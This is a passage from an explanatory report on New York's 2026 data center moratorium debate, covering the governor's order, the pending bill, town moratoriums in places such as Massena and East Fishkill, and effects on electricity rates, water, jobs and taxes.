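Kelles also wanted a broader study. In July she said the bill would cover electronic waste, farmland and public health, which the order did not list. The September draft scope included farmland and public health, which answered part of her criticism. The bill would still put DEC in charge of the study and require it to consult the Department of Health, which is close to what Earthjustice and its allies asked for in November. DEC would also have to report how much discounted electricity and public money data centers receive.

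A law would be harder to undo than an executive order, which Hochul or a later governor can amend or withdraw without a vote in the Legislature. Repealing the bill's hearing rules or renewable targets would take another law.

### Why Hochul did not simply sign it

Gonzalez accepted the argument from Hochul's staff that the bill was complicated and an order would be faster. In Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, she said she was "really supportive" of the governor's approach and had worked with Hochul's office because she agreed the state had to act quickly. She expected the talks on her bill to produce clearer guidelines for public hearings.

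The bill's other provisions explain Hochul's choice more convincingly than speed alone, because its moratorium would also have started on the day she signed it. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* points out that the bill pairs a temporary moratorium with permanent regulations, and signing it would have meant accepting both. A governor could reasonably want a pause right away and more time to decide whether a 5 MW data center should have to buy 90% renewable electricity.

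The New York State Business Council, which represents employers, opposes the bill partly because of its renewable mandate, according to *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). Some environmentalists also praised the order. Julie Tighe, president of the New York League of Conservation Voters, called it "a thoughtful step" that would give the state time to set strong rules.

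Assemblyman Bill Conrad, a Tonawanda Democrat who voted for the bill, told Buffalo Toronto Public Media that Hochul may have been right to move fast on the parts she agreed with, but he also thought she was trying to appease people. "Why wouldn't she just sign our bill?" he asked. He expected her to seek amendments.

Gonzalez supported the order but was still touring the state in August to promote the bill. *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) reported on September 1 that about 200 people had gathered in Lansing, near Ithaca, to urge Hochul to sign it. Later that month, Hochul announced new transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements for data center developers and operators, according to Hallum's *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (2026). She was evidently willing to add rules without waiting for a deal on the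 bill.

### What the June poll asked

The Siena Research Institute polled New Yorkers from June 17 to 23, after the Legislature passed the bill and three weeks before the order. It asked whether "a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers in New York" would be good or bad for the state. RCBJ reports that 46% said it would be good and 21% said it would be bad. The other 33% were undecided or did not know.

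In the poll, supporters of a moratorium outnumbered opponents by more than two to one but were not a majority. The question did not define "large" or mention the bill's permanent rules, so someone who answered "good" could have been satisfied with either threshold. The poll is therefore good evidence that a pause was popular, but it is no evidence that New Yorkers wanted the stricter one.

In October, groups that wanted a slower and broader state review said in readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026) that New Yorkers "overwhelmingly oppose AI data centers", citing a September Siena poll. The earlier June results do not support "overwhelmingly", though a person can dislike data centers and still be unsure about a moratorium.

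### Still undecided in early December

As of December 2, Hochul had not signed or vetoed the bill or announced a deal to amend it. Gonzalez spoke at a rally for the bill that day, and Dalban reported that it had not yet reached the governor. Hochul has until the end of the year to sign it.

The delay is partly Hochul's own choice. Her office usually calls for bills in batches, and she has often left controversial ones until late in the year, according to Hughes (2026) in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. In November she acted on a batch of 61 bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21. She negotiated "chapter amendments" for at least five of the 61. In these deals, she approves a bill now and lawmakers agree to pass changes the next year, as Clark (2026) explains in *Full list*. A similar deal could let Hochul sign the data center bill while raising its threshold or softening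 its renewable targets.

Hodgson Russ and RCBJ both thought in July that a veto was likely because Hochul had already issued her own moratorium. Her staff said talks were continuing, which makes a veto less certain but doesn't rule it out.

In June, the bill passed each house with two votes more than the two thirds needed to override a veto, which is 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members. But overrides are rare in New York, and some Democrats who voted for the bill might not want to defy a governor of their own party. Lawmakers would also have to return to Albany before their terms end on December 31, so a veto in the last week of December would leave them almost no time.

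## Other sites, and whether state permits or town rules decide

A large data center usually needs approval from both the state and the town, so either can hold it up. DEC's hold is temporary, while a town can turn a project down for good or write zoning that keeps out data centers of every size.

Of four places outside Albany and Portland, the order matters most in Massena and probably matters in Lysander. It has had little or no effect in Orangetown and East Fishkill.

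| Town | Proposal | Local decision | Effect of the state order | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orangetown, Rockland County | 15 MW expansion | Planning Board required a full environmental review on July 8 | None, because the whole site stays under 50 MW | Review under way in August |
| Lysander, Onondaga County | 300 MW | Six-month moratorium passed on May 7 | Holds the project if it needs a discretionary DEC permit | Moratorium due to run out around November; renewal not confirmed |
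| East Fishkill, Dutchess County | 1,000 MW, never formally filed with the town | Freeze until July 2029 on data centers over 20 MW | No application to hold | Gone from the grid queue by late June |
| Massena, St. Lawrence County | 635 MW | Town Board rejected a six-month moratorium, 3-2, in September | Almost certainly holds the project's air permit | Local review unfinished in late November |

### DataBank's expansion in Orangetown

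DataBank already runs a data center in Orangeburg, part of the town of Orangetown, and wants to add 77,862 square feet. Unlike people in Portland and Albany, its neighbors are objecting to the expansion of a data center they already live beside. *Data center fight grows in Orangetown as moratoriums loom* (Hopwood, 2026) quotes David Rosen, a neighbor who opposes the expansion, as saying people there were "living through hell". DataBank's chief executive, Raul Martynek, defended the project in the same report.

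The company hoped to expand without a full environmental review, but on July 8 the town's Planning Board voted to require one, as Guerra (2026) reported in *Orangetown Planning Board denies DataBank’s request to avoid environmental review*. The vote was unanimous and followed months of public protest, according to RCBJ. The board issued a "positive declaration", a finding under SEQRA that a project may have significant environmental effects. DataBank must now complete an environmental impact study before it can expand, and News 12 (2026) reported in August that the study was under way.

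Hochul signed her order six days after that vote, but its threshold was too high to cover DataBank's expansion. The local Planning Board therefore did more for DataBank's neighbors than the governor did. Its positive declaration leads to a study, and the board can still approve the expansion if the study satisfies it.

On August 25 the Town Board passed a six-month moratorium on applications for new data centers and battery storage. Town Supervisor Teresa Kenny said it does not apply to DataBank because the company's plan was already before the Planning Board, according to News 12. Residents were dissatisfied with the moratorium (Guerra, *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium*, 2026). Neither the state's pause nor the town's covers the DataBank project, which residents had come to protest, so its future depends on the Planning Board's review.

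### Lysander's six months

Lysander, near Syracuse, acted before the state did. A developer had proposed the Ranalli Lysander Data Center, a 300 MW project on 120 acres. According to the Town of Lysander's *Data Center Moratorium Updates* (2026), the Town Board voted 4-0 on April 24 to refer a six-month moratorium to the Planning Board, which recommended it 5-0 three days later. Planning Board minutes from the Town of Lysander (2026) show that the moratorium would cover the siting, development and construction of data centers.

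More than 350 residents came to the meeting on May 7, the Rockefeller Institute (2026) reports, and the Town Board passed the six-month moratorium unanimously. The town had asked speakers to address only the moratorium, not the pros and cons of data centers. That rule was sensible for a hearing on a temporary law, but most residents probably came because of their views on data centers.

The town then set up an advisory committee. The Town of Lysander's *Data Center Information* (2026) page lists an agenda for a committee meeting on June 26. The six-month moratorium would have ended on November 7, or a little later if the law took effect after the vote. It is unclear whether the Town Board renewed the moratorium or replaced it with new zoning rules.

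If the moratorium lapsed, the state's pause became the main obstacle to the project. Central Current, a Syracuse news site, says the order blocks the Lysander data center for now. That is probably right, but only if the project needs a discretionary DEC permit, most likely for its backup power. The Massena developer plans 316 diesel generators for 635 MW, and at the same ratio a 300 MW data center would have about 150. That many generators could well need an air permit that DEC has the discretion to refuse.

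### East Fishkill's freeze until 2029

East Fishkill's Town Board voted unanimously on June 25 not to permit or consider data centers over 20 MW until July 2029. Treetop Development had proposed a 1,000 MW data center in the area, and in April the grid operator's queue also listed projects of 800 MW and 150 MW there, according to WAMC's *East Fishkill passes 3-year data center freeze* (2026). The resolution cites rising energy costs and three federally listed toxic waste sites that have affected the town's groundwater.

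The town had received no formal application for any of this. Supervisor Nicholas D'Alessandro told News 12 (*East Fishkill to pass moratorium on data centers*, 2026) that landowners are free to explore new uses for their land, but that this is far from having an approved project. At the hearing, he suggested that residents take their concerns to the governor. Chris Frolick, a resident, scolded him for it and said the town's opposition was obvious.

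Treetop's proposal no longer appeared in the grid queue by the day after the vote. Hochul's order came almost three weeks later, so it can't have caused the withdrawal. Given the timing, the town's freeze probably didn't cause it either, though the opposition that led to the freeze may have contributed. Treetop did not answer WAMC's questions.

The freeze matters more for later projects. If the state finishes its study by July 2027, DEC will start processing permits again, but East Fishkill won't consider a large data center for another two years. A developer could ask the Town Board to repeal the freeze early, but the board would have to reverse a unanimous vote. Councilmember Marianne Flores wants to use the three years for a task force of planners, engineers, utility experts, businesses and residents. Three years is long enough to write good rules, but Lysander's six months may not have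 been.

### Massena votes down a moratorium

Massena, on the St. Lawrence River near the Canadian border, has the largest of the four proposals still moving forward. NYDIG, a New York company that runs data centers and mines bitcoin, including in a former aluminum smelter in Massena, wants to shut that mine and build three data centers on 865 acres of the surrounding site. Its lawyer, Haubenreich (2026), set out the plan for the town's Planning Board in April in *Massena Data Center Site Plan Application*. Haubenreich's firm, Phillips Lytle, also published one of the early legal analyses of Hochul's order.

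Portland's attorney treated data centers as forbidden because the town's zoning did not provide for them. Massena's zoning did not mention them either, but NYDIG argues that its project is allowed in the industrial district because a data center resembles manufacturing, processing, storage and warehousing. The company was apparently not certain, since it also urged the town to adopt a pending amendment naming data centers as a permitted use. One reason it gave was the "increasing prevalence of community opposition to such facilities".

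Residents had spoken against such a change in January. One speaker linked cancer rates in the area to its old manufacturing plants and worried about contaminants in the river, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Public says no to data centers in Massena industrial zones* (2026). Massena has three major federal cleanup sites along its rivers, so residents have more reason than most to distrust a promise that an industrial site will be clean.

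In mid-September, Massena's Town Board voted 3-2 against a six-month moratorium. New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026) reports that the board heard more than an hour of comments in a room so full that some people had to stand outside. Mohawks United in Safety and Health, a group from the neighboring Mohawk community of Akwesasne, led the opposition. Residents had spent months lobbying for the moratorium, according to North Country Now's *Massena town board split on future of data centers in North Country*.

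The Town Board declined to add another obstacle, but NYDIG still needs the Planning Board to approve its site plan and the division of the land into lots. Both decisions have to wait for the environmental review, so the headline about a cleared path overstates what the Town Board's vote did.

Since then the town has been preparing for a long review. In October it hired a Syracuse law firm, Hancock Estabrook, to help with data center regulations and site plan reviews (North Country Now's *Town of Massena hires Syracuse firm*). By late November a consultant for the Planning Board had identified engineering firms for the environmental work (North Country Now's *Massena Planning Board facing further scrutiny after engineering firms identified*). One resident has threatened a class action lawsuit against the town if the project goes ahead (North Country Now's *Massena resident says class action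 lawsuit next step*).

Local opinion is mixed. The Town Board heard more than two and a half hours of public comment at a special meeting in early December, and North Country Now's *Data center proposal finds moderate support* reported a different tone. But *Data center opposition grows but discourse more civil during recent meeting*, also from North Country Now, describes well over 100 Akwesasne Mohawks criticizing the board. The two reports may be about the same meeting.

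### The state permits that Massena needs

It is still unclear whether Kenwood needs a state permit, but NYDIG says in its application that it expects to need an Air State Facility Permit from DEC because of its 316 diesel generators and gas heating. That permit is more extensive than the routine air registrations that DEC can still issue during the pause. NYDIG says its emissions would stay below the level for a major pollution source and that it would accept a cap on them.

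The project would probably need other DEC approvals. NYDIG would pump cooling water from the St. Lawrence from April through October and return part of it through settling basins owned by the aluminum company Alcoa. Withdrawing and discharging river water on this scale would normally involve DEC, although Alcoa's existing permits might cover some of the discharge. Construction would also disturb 0.87 acres of wetlands. The developer says neither state nor federal law protects them, but agencies were still reviewing them in April.

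The order almost certainly applies, because each of the three buildings would exceed 50 MW by itself and a commercial data center does not fit the exemptions. The project could still avoid the order if a DEC application was complete before July 14, but that is very unlikely. According to the application to the town, no state or local agency may act until the SEQRA review is finished, and in November the Planning Board was still arranging for engineers to work on that review.

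So far, though, the order may not have delayed NYDIG. Even without a pause, DEC could not have issued the air permit in the fall because the environmental review was incomplete. The pause will delay the company only if the Planning Board finishes its work before the state finishes the statewide study. The board could also reject the site plan, which would make the pause irrelevant.

### What towns can do with a moratorium

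More than 100 municipalities nationwide had passed data center moratoriums by early August, according to BTPM's *Tonawanda Town Board passes data center moratorium* (2026). Several New York towns passed theirs after Hochul signed the order, which suggests local officials did not think the state's pause was enough.

The Town of Tonawanda, near Buffalo, voted unanimously on August 3 for a moratorium on data centers of 20 MW or more. The town has one data center application, for a 300 MW project on the site of a former coke plant. A threshold lower than the state's makes no difference to a project of that size, but the town also put local approvals on hold, which the governor had not done.

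Two large Long Island towns chose longer pauses. Brookhaven, which was facing a proposal for 176.6 MW in Yaphank, passed an 18-month moratorium two days after the order (MacGowan, 2026, *Brookhaven Town OKs 18-month AI data center moratorium*). Islip's runs until February 28, 2028 (Kmack, 2026, *Islip Town Board sets 18-month ban on new data centers in community*). Both should last at least several months beyond July 2027, Hochul's target date, which gives the towns time to read the state's findings before they have to decide anything.

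A moratorium only helps if the town does something with it. Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*, collected advice from 17 public guides. They suggest that towns:

- make every data center go through a public approval, even in an industrial zone;
- regulate constant noise as well as loud noise;
- refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements, and require developers to name the company that will use the building;
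- ask the utility to confirm in writing that it has enough capacity;
- collect money in advance for cleaning up the site if the owner leaves.

Some of these rules would have changed disputes elsewhere in the state. A rule on naming the user would have required Stream to identify its secret tenant at STAMP, and residents want a cleanup fund at Kenwood. A town can write all of these rules into its zoning without waiting for the state.

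These powers can be hard to use. In 2025 the Town Board of Lansing, on Cayuga Lake, proposed a one-year pause on new development while it rewrote its zoning. Critics said the pause unfairly targeted a data center that TeraWulf planned at an old power plant. TeraWulf threatened legal action, and the board unanimously withdrew the proposal, as *Lansing drops land-use moratorium after public pressure* (2025) reports.

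On November 18, 2026, the board tried again and voted 3-2 for a zoning change that prohibits data centers and cryptocurrency mines. But landowners had filed a protest petition. If the petition qualifies under state law, the change needs four of five votes, and the ban fails. Town lawyers were still reviewing the petition two days later, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026). Resident Ben Basem objected that "Land does not vote, people do" in an opponents' press release, readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026).

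According to the release, it is also unclear whether the governor's order would affect TeraWulf's 300 MW project. If the local ban fails and the project needs no discretionary DEC permit, residents could have neither the ban nor the order to stop it.

### The case for local control

New York towns control land use through zoning and site plan review, and Hochul said in May that where to put data centers was a local matter. On June 1, St. Lawrence County, which includes Massena, passed a resolution that affirmed local authority over data center sites and urged its towns and villages to consider moratoriums, according to the Rockefeller Institute. In Perth, northwest of Albany, Supervisor Greg Fagan said the town's own one-year moratorium was partly meant to keep control local.

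The principle behind local control is that the people who will live with a building should have the most say over it, through officials they can vote out. They can also judge what their town needs. A town that has lost its main employer may accept noise and traffic in exchange for jobs and tax revenue that a wealthier suburb would turn down. Massena's smelter closed in 2014, and NYDIG promises about 200 permanent jobs there. *A Plattsburgh man planned a data center in Chateaugay* (Russell, 2026) reports that Massena town officials support NYDIG's project, while residents have pushed back against a smaller proposal in Chateaugay, another town near the border. Under local control, the two towns could reach different decisions and both could be right.

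Orangetown is the best evidence for this argument. A 15 MW expansion mostly affects its immediate neighbors, and the local board dealt with those effects while the state's threshold excluded the project. East Fishkill also supports the argument because the town chose a longer pause than the governor did. Lysander's board responded quickly to its residents too, although its moratorium was too short to protect them for long.

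Massena is a harder case because people in Akwesasne live near the site and share the river but do not elect Massena's Town Board. If three board members want the project to continue, Mohawk opponents can do little under local control beyond speaking at hearings. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation was in a similar position at STAMP, where it wanted DEC to lead the environmental review. For neighbors like these, a state agency may be the only public body that can stop a project and has some duty to consider them.

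Both sides tend to prefer whichever level of government agrees with them. GCEDC's president defended "local decision-making rights" when the state threatened the STAMP project. Opponents of TeraWulf called the Lansing ban democratic, while opponents of the STAMP data center want the state to overrule local officials. There can be good reasons for favoring local control in one case and state control in another, especially when the people affected have no local vote.

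### The case for state action

Town boards are small, and many of their members serve part time or as volunteers. Large developers bring lawyers, engineers and hundreds of pages of documents. NYDIG's application, for example, puts peak water use at 800 gallons a minute or 2.7 million gallons a day, but 800 gallons a minute is about 1.15 million gallons a day. Somebody in Massena has to notice the discrepancy, ask which figure is right and understand how that much water use would affect the river.

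The four cases give this argument partial support. Orangetown's Planning Board was able to refuse DataBank's request to skip the review. Massena's boards have hired outside lawyers and looked for engineers, so a town can get expert help, but they were still choosing that help nearly eight months after NYDIG applied. Lansing's retreat in 2025 shows that a small town may give up a defensible rule because it can't afford to fight for it in court. State standards would not remove that risk, but they would give a town a stronger legal basis than a rule it wrote alone.

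The argument is stronger for effects that cross town lines. At full power, the Massena data center would use electricity equal to about 70% of the nearby Moses-Saunders Dam's output. A planning board can examine traffic, lighting and noise at the property line, but it has no authority over the state's power supply and can't easily add up the effects of projects in other towns. Mary Holland-Bavis, Assemblymember Kelles's chief of staff, told Central Current that New York needs to understand the combined effect of many large data centers as well as the demands of each one. This applies much more strongly to 300 MW in Lysander or 635 MW in Massena than to 15 MW in Orangetown, which is a good reason for the state to set some size threshold, whether at 50 MW or 20 MW.

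A third argument is that local rules form a patchwork. East Fishkill has paused data centers until July 2029 and Islip until February 2028, while Massena has no town moratorium. Dryden, near Ithaca, has banned new data centers permanently. Grandell Logan, the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's spokesperson, described a "Hydra effect", in which a data center defeated in one community appears in another. If he is right, strict towns push projects toward the towns least able to resist them. None of the four cases proves this. Treetop's proposal disappeared from East Fishkill, but nobody has shown that it moved to another town. Still, companies do compare sites, and they probably consider which towns have moratoriums.

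Some people who support data centers want state rules for a similar reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research group, told Central Current that states should lead in regulating them. He thinks clear rules now would protect residents and spare developers harsher restrictions later. But he opposes a permanent statewide ban because he fears other states would copy it and the United States would lose ground to China in artificial intelligence.

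State standards and local control are compatible as long as the state sets a minimum and lets towns go further. The order works roughly this way today. East Fishkill can refuse a data center that DEC would allow, but a data center that Massena approves still can't be built without DEC permits. This favors refusal, because a project has to satisfy both the state and the town. Towns that want a data center have a fair complaint about that, but it is weaker when most of the effects of the electricity use, and some of the pollution, would fall on people outside the town.

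In Massena, the state can also influence the outcome apart from DEC, because NYDIG needs the New York Power Authority, a state-owned utility, to connect the site. NYDIG's plan depends on extending a disused transmission line from the dam. Although the town board has declined to block the project, NYDIG can't reach 635 MW without the state's cooperation.

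## Electricity, water, jobs and taxes in the host communities

EKG says its Kenwood data center in Albany would not raise other customers' electric rates, would need little water and would employ 125 to 175 people. In Portland, the Town Board hoped for tax revenue from a data center, while residents expected higher bills and harm to Lake Erie.

### Kenwood's electricity use in homes and jobs

EKG asked the grid operator for 180 MW in November 2025, mentioned 100 MW in June 2026 and gave no figure in August. The November request sets an upper limit of about 1.58 million megawatt-hours a year, which is what a data center would use if it drew 180 MW for all 8,760 hours.

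The average American household uses 10,791 kilowatt-hours (about 10.8 megawatt-hours) of electricity a year, according to the US Energy Information Administration. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a Rockefeller Institute policy brief (Scott, 2026), uses this average to compare data centers with homes. The table makes the same comparison for Kenwood, then divides the number of homes by the number of permanent data center jobs EKG has promised.

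| Maximum power | Electricity used in a year at full power | Equivalent number of homes | Homes per permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 MW (November 2025 request) | 1,576,800 MWh | 146,000 | 835 to 1,170 |
| 100 MW (June 2026 figure) | 876,000 MWh | 81,000 | 465 to 650 |
| 50 MW (the order's threshold) | 438,000 MWh | 41,000 | 230 to 325 |

Actual use would be lower, because a data center rarely runs at its maximum all year. But even the bottom row shows far more electricity per job than a factory can need. Edwards Vacuum's planned factory at the STAMP industrial park, with 600 jobs and 7 MW, would use about as much electricity per job as nine homes. This makes jobs a weak reason for a city to want a data center, though it doesn't show that the power is wasted, since a data center does useful work for customers elsewhere.

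Nobody can do this calculation for Portland. Scott estimates that a "micro" data center uses as much electricity as 80 to 120 homes. A 50 MW facility on the golf course would use as much as 41,000 homes do.

### Why a separate meter does not protect other customers

EKG bases its promise about rates on a separate meter, but New York already requires new customers to pay for the grid upgrades that directly benefit them, as well as for their metered power. The New York Public Service Commission restated this principle, called "beneficiary pays", in February. EKG would therefore have to pay for the equipment that connects Kenwood to the grid.

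Other customers may still have to help pay for upgrades farther away. If the extra demand at Kenwood required larger transformers or new lines elsewhere, that equipment would serve many customers, and the utility could try to recover part of the cost from all of them.

Utilities also recover these costs over decades, and a data center may close sooner. Suppose a utility spends $60 million on a substation and expects a data center to repay it over 30 years. If the data center closes after 10 years, $40 million remains unpaid, ignoring interest, and the utility's other customers may have to cover it. Regulators call such equipment a stranded asset.

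A large new customer can also raise the price of the power itself for everyone, even if it pays its own bill in full. In a wholesale electricity market, the grid operator generally uses the cheapest power plants first and adds more expensive ones as demand rises. The last plant it needs sets the price for all the power sold in that hour.

Some upstate New York communities have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. They run their own electric utilities and receive a fixed allocation of cheap hydropower from the New York Power Authority. When they need more than that, they buy more expensive power and recover the cost from all their customers. For example, a village might already be using all 20 MW of its cheap power when a data center arrives and needs another 10 MW, which costs three times as much. If everyone pays the average price, existing customers pay two thirds more per unit,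 although they use no more power than before.

In 2018 the commission let these utilities charge data centers and cryptocurrency mines special rates to prevent such increases. It now cites that decision as an example of how rates can protect other customers. EKG could therefore be right that a data center doesn't have to raise its neighbors' bills, but the protection would come from the rates that regulators set.

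A large user might lower other people's bills. Many of a utility's costs, such as maintaining its lines, stay about the same however much electricity it sells. If a data center pays more than the cost of serving it, the surplus can help cover those fixed costs. The commission wants to explore this possibility, which is the strongest argument for welcoming a large customer. For this to work at Kenwood, regulators would have to know how much power the data center needs and what upgrades that would require.

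### What happened to bills in other states

Scott compares electricity costs in several states with many data centers. The increases are for roughly the year to late 2025.

| State | Data centers | Increase in residential electricity costs |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 570 | 13% |
| Texas | 407 | 3.8% |
| California | 288 | 1.2% |
| Illinois | 210 | 15% |
| Ohio | 195 | 12% |
| National average | | 6% |

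Opponents often cite Virginia and Illinois, and supporters can point to Texas. The table doesn't prove either side right, because it counts buildings rather than megawatts and because fuel prices, inflation and repairs to old lines also affect bills. California's small increase came on top of some of the highest rates in the country.

Studies that try to isolate the effect of data centers on electricity bills are more useful. Virginia's legislative audit commission projects that data center demand will add $33 a month to residential bills by 2040, or nearly $400 a year. Scott cites a Washington Post report that this demand had raised monthly home bills in Columbus, Ohio, by $27. These figures show that the effect can be large, but both places have far more data centers than Albany, so the figures can't be used to estimate what one building would cost Albany residents.

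New York has little evidence of its own about how data centers affect their host communities. In January, E&E News' *Hochul targets data centers over cost concerns* reported that the state had not seen major new data center development. Scott describes steep rate increases in a part of western New York where two data centers had opened, but the data centers' owners blame many factors, and nobody has separated the effects of each.

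In March, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to fund the grid upgrades their data centers need and to pay for the power capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. EKG is not among the signers Scott lists, and the pledge isn't legally binding. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that states need enforceable protections for customers instead of voluntary ones. A contract or a utility rate would give Albany residents terms they could enforce if the developer sold the building.

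### What the Grid Acceleration Fund would change

Hochul's proposed Grid Acceleration Fund is one way to turn such promises into requirements. Each of its possible parts deals with a different cost.

Data centers could have to make capital contributions before they start using power. In the substation example, a developer that paid the $60 million at the start would leave no debt behind if it closed after ten years. Phillips Lytle (2026) says DPS would also consider working with utilities to identify which grid improvements the contributions should pay for. This could help with upgrades that serve many customers, where it is harder to tell who benefits.

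An insurance pool funded by all developers would cover losses that those payments miss. It could pay for equipment left behind when a developer fails, spreading the risk across the industry instead of leaving it with households. The state would have to set contributions high enough to cover several data centers closing at once, which could happen in an artificial intelligence downturn.

The fund could also require data centers to take part in demand response, which means cutting their electricity use when supply is short. That would reduce the need to run the most expensive power plants. Some computing work can wait a few hours, but a data center that handles hospital records or payments can't cut back as much.

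To deal with the supply problem more directly, data centers might have to pay for new clean power plants or batteries dedicated to their own operations, as Davis Polk explains. A 100 MW data center would put much less pressure on the wholesale price if it added about as much supply as it used, during the same hours. Solar panels alone would not do this, since a data center runs all night.

Sataua (2026), in *‘New York will lead the way’*, compares the fund to President Trump's proposal for a national wealth fund. The comparison is loose, because New York's money would go toward the grid rather than into public savings. Residents near Kenwood, like customers across the state, would benefit mainly by avoiding costs. The fund would not pay for noise barriers or a neighborhood park, which a city would have to negotiate separately.

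For now, the fund does not protect Albany or Portland. DPS still has to decide whether to recommend it, how much each developer would pay and whether smaller data centers would contribute.

### Cooling systems and water use

How much water a data center needs depends mostly on its cooling system. Evaporative cooling uses the most, because water evaporates, usually from a cooling tower, and the operator has to keep replacing it.

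Air cooling relies on fans and chillers. A closed-loop system reuses its liquid, so it needs little new water once the operator has filled it. But the building can still use a lot of water if the loop passes its heat to a cooling tower, so a planning board should ask about the whole system, not only whether it is closed-loop.

EKG says it will use air cooling at Kenwood and that this would need little water, which is plausible. In Kansas City, Edged opened a 26 MW data center that uses no water for cooling, according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Edged Data Centers opens new data center in Kansas City*. That facility is about a quarter of the size EKG described in June, so it shows that the method works but not what it would cost at Kenwood's scale. The city could make the low-water design a condition of approval, which would stop EKG from changing the cooling system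 later without permission.

Portland residents may have read Scott's estimate, repeated in a Post-Journal column about the local debate, that a hyperscale data center can use 5 million gallons of water a day. That figure is for very large facilities, some with more than a million square feet. Scott's figure for an average company data center is 300,000 gallons a day, and the Kansas City building uses none for cooling. Nobody can estimate water use at Sugar Hill without knowing the data center's size and cooling method.

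The effect of a data center's water use also depends on the source. Five million gallons a day would barely affect the level of Lake Erie, but it could overwhelm a small town's treatment plant. A data center that pumped cooling water from the lake and returned it would consume little, but the returned water would be warmer and might contain treatment chemicals. For Mitchell Cummings, the Fredonia resident who worried about the lake's quality, that discharge would matter more than the total number of gallons.

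In Newton County, Georgia, where water is scarce, a Meta data center accounts for 10% of the county's water use, Scott reports, and the county could run short by 2030. Water rates are due to rise 33% over two years, compared with the usual 2% a year. A family living 1,000 feet from the data center found that their well had filled with sediment. They suspected the data center's construction, but Scott does not report proof of the cause. Portland has a far larger source of water nearby, though it could face the same question of who pays to expand the treatment plant and pipes.

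Brookings says estimates of data centers' effects vary widely because researchers can't get companies' own data. A town can partly solve this for its own site by requiring the developer to report the facility's expected peak daily water use as well as its yearly average. The daily peak matters because an evaporative cooling system needs most of its water on the hottest days, when homes and farms also need more.

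### Permanent jobs and construction jobs

EKG's promise of 125 to 175 permanent jobs at the Kenwood data center looks high next to other projects. Stream promises 125 jobs at its proposed 500 MW data center in Genesee County. In Virginia, CleanArc plans a campus of nearly 1,000 MW that will employ only 50 people at full capacity, according to the governor's office (*Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces CleanArc Data Centers Invests $3 Billion*, 2025). Google's data center in The Dalles, Oregon, employs 200 operators in 1.3 million square feet. At that ratio, the 250,000-square-foot building EKG described in August would employ about 38.

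EKG's number could still be right. A data center that rents space to many customers may need more staff per megawatt than one that serves a single technology company, and EKG may be counting security guards, cleaners and other contractors. The company could settle the question by publishing a list of positions and who would employ them. Without that list, Albany's council should not assume that the data center itself will employ as many people as EKG says.

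Construction would employ many more people for a few years. The studies Scott reviews found 12 to 30 temporary construction jobs for each permanent one. A typical data center in Virginia employs about 1,500 workers during construction. At those ratios, it would have 50 to 125 permanent jobs, and the top of that range matches the bottom of EKG's.

Northern Virginia gets steadier construction work because companies there keep building, so electricians can move from one finished building to the next. The Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry group, estimated that data centers supported about 78,000 jobs across Virginia in 2023, including 36,700 in construction and 17,900 in operations. Albany or Portland would have a single project, and many of its construction workers might commute from elsewhere.

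Job forecasts can also change after officials have used them. The University of Georgia lowered its published estimates of the jobs and economic benefits from data centers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). New York's Public Service Commission wrote in its February order that data centers often create fewer jobs and less economic development than other industries the state wants to attract.

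Fifty permanent jobs would mean more in a small town like Portland than in Albany, particularly if local people could get them. Portland's board could ask for local hiring and training in return for a zoning change.

### New York's sales tax exemption

A data center can pay property tax on its land and buildings and sales tax on what it buys. The sales tax can be very large because the computers often cost more than the building, and owners replace them every few years.

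New York has exempted equipment for "internet data centers" from sales tax since 2000, when Governor George Pataki wanted to attract young internet companies. The exemption covers servers, storage, cooling and power equipment, and their installation and repair. The state expected it to cost $9 million a year. In 2026 the tax department put the cost at $12 million, according to Government Technology's *Dial-Up Era Tax Break Could Cost New York on Data Centers*. The new generation of data centers could push that cost far higher.

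It isn't clear whether these newer data centers qualify for the exemption. The tax department's 2014 guidance describes a business that gives customers secure, uninterrupted access to their web pages. A data center that trains artificial intelligence models may not host any web pages. TeraWulf, which also wants to build in Lansing, told Niagara County in February that the exemption applied to its Lake Mariner data center regardless of size. County officials doubted this and hired lawyers to investigate. They had asked the state for a ruling several times but had received no answer.

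The dispute matters a great deal to Niagara County, a small county that collects about $100 million a year from its 4% sales tax. TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion in bonds to pay for part of its expansion. If the company spent all of that on taxable equipment, the county's share of the tax would be $128 million. Some of the money will go to other expenses, so the real loss would be smaller.

Hochul wants to end these tax breaks in 2027. "There should not be any tax breaks," she said on July 20 (French, 2026, *Hochul goes after tax incentives for data centers*). Her plan would also end incentives that developers negotiate with local economic development agencies. Those agencies can waive sales tax without using the 2000 law, as the one in Genesee County has proposed to do for Stream, so repealing only that law would still allow such waivers.

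*Support for Gov. Hochul’s Commitment to Pass Law* (2026), from the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, backs a bill that would go further by also banning property tax breaks for data centers and ending their access to cheap power from the New York Power Authority. The property tax provision could matter most for Portland, which would collect much less from a data center if a county agency excused the owner from much of the property tax.

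Defenders of tax breaks can reply that 38 states offer incentives for data centers, so New York could lose projects if it stops offering them. A Georgia state audit provides some evidence on how many. It estimated that about 70% of data center construction there would have gone ahead without the state's tax exemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*. The audit projected that the exemption would cost $625 million in the next fiscal year. If the same share applies to the cost, nearly $440 million would go to projects that would have been built anyway.

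The other 30% is a loss for places that want data centers. But New York could accept some of that loss and still benefit overall, especially if the projects that leave would have brought in the least revenue. Microsoft said in January that it would stop seeking local tax breaks, which suggests that at least one large company can do without them.

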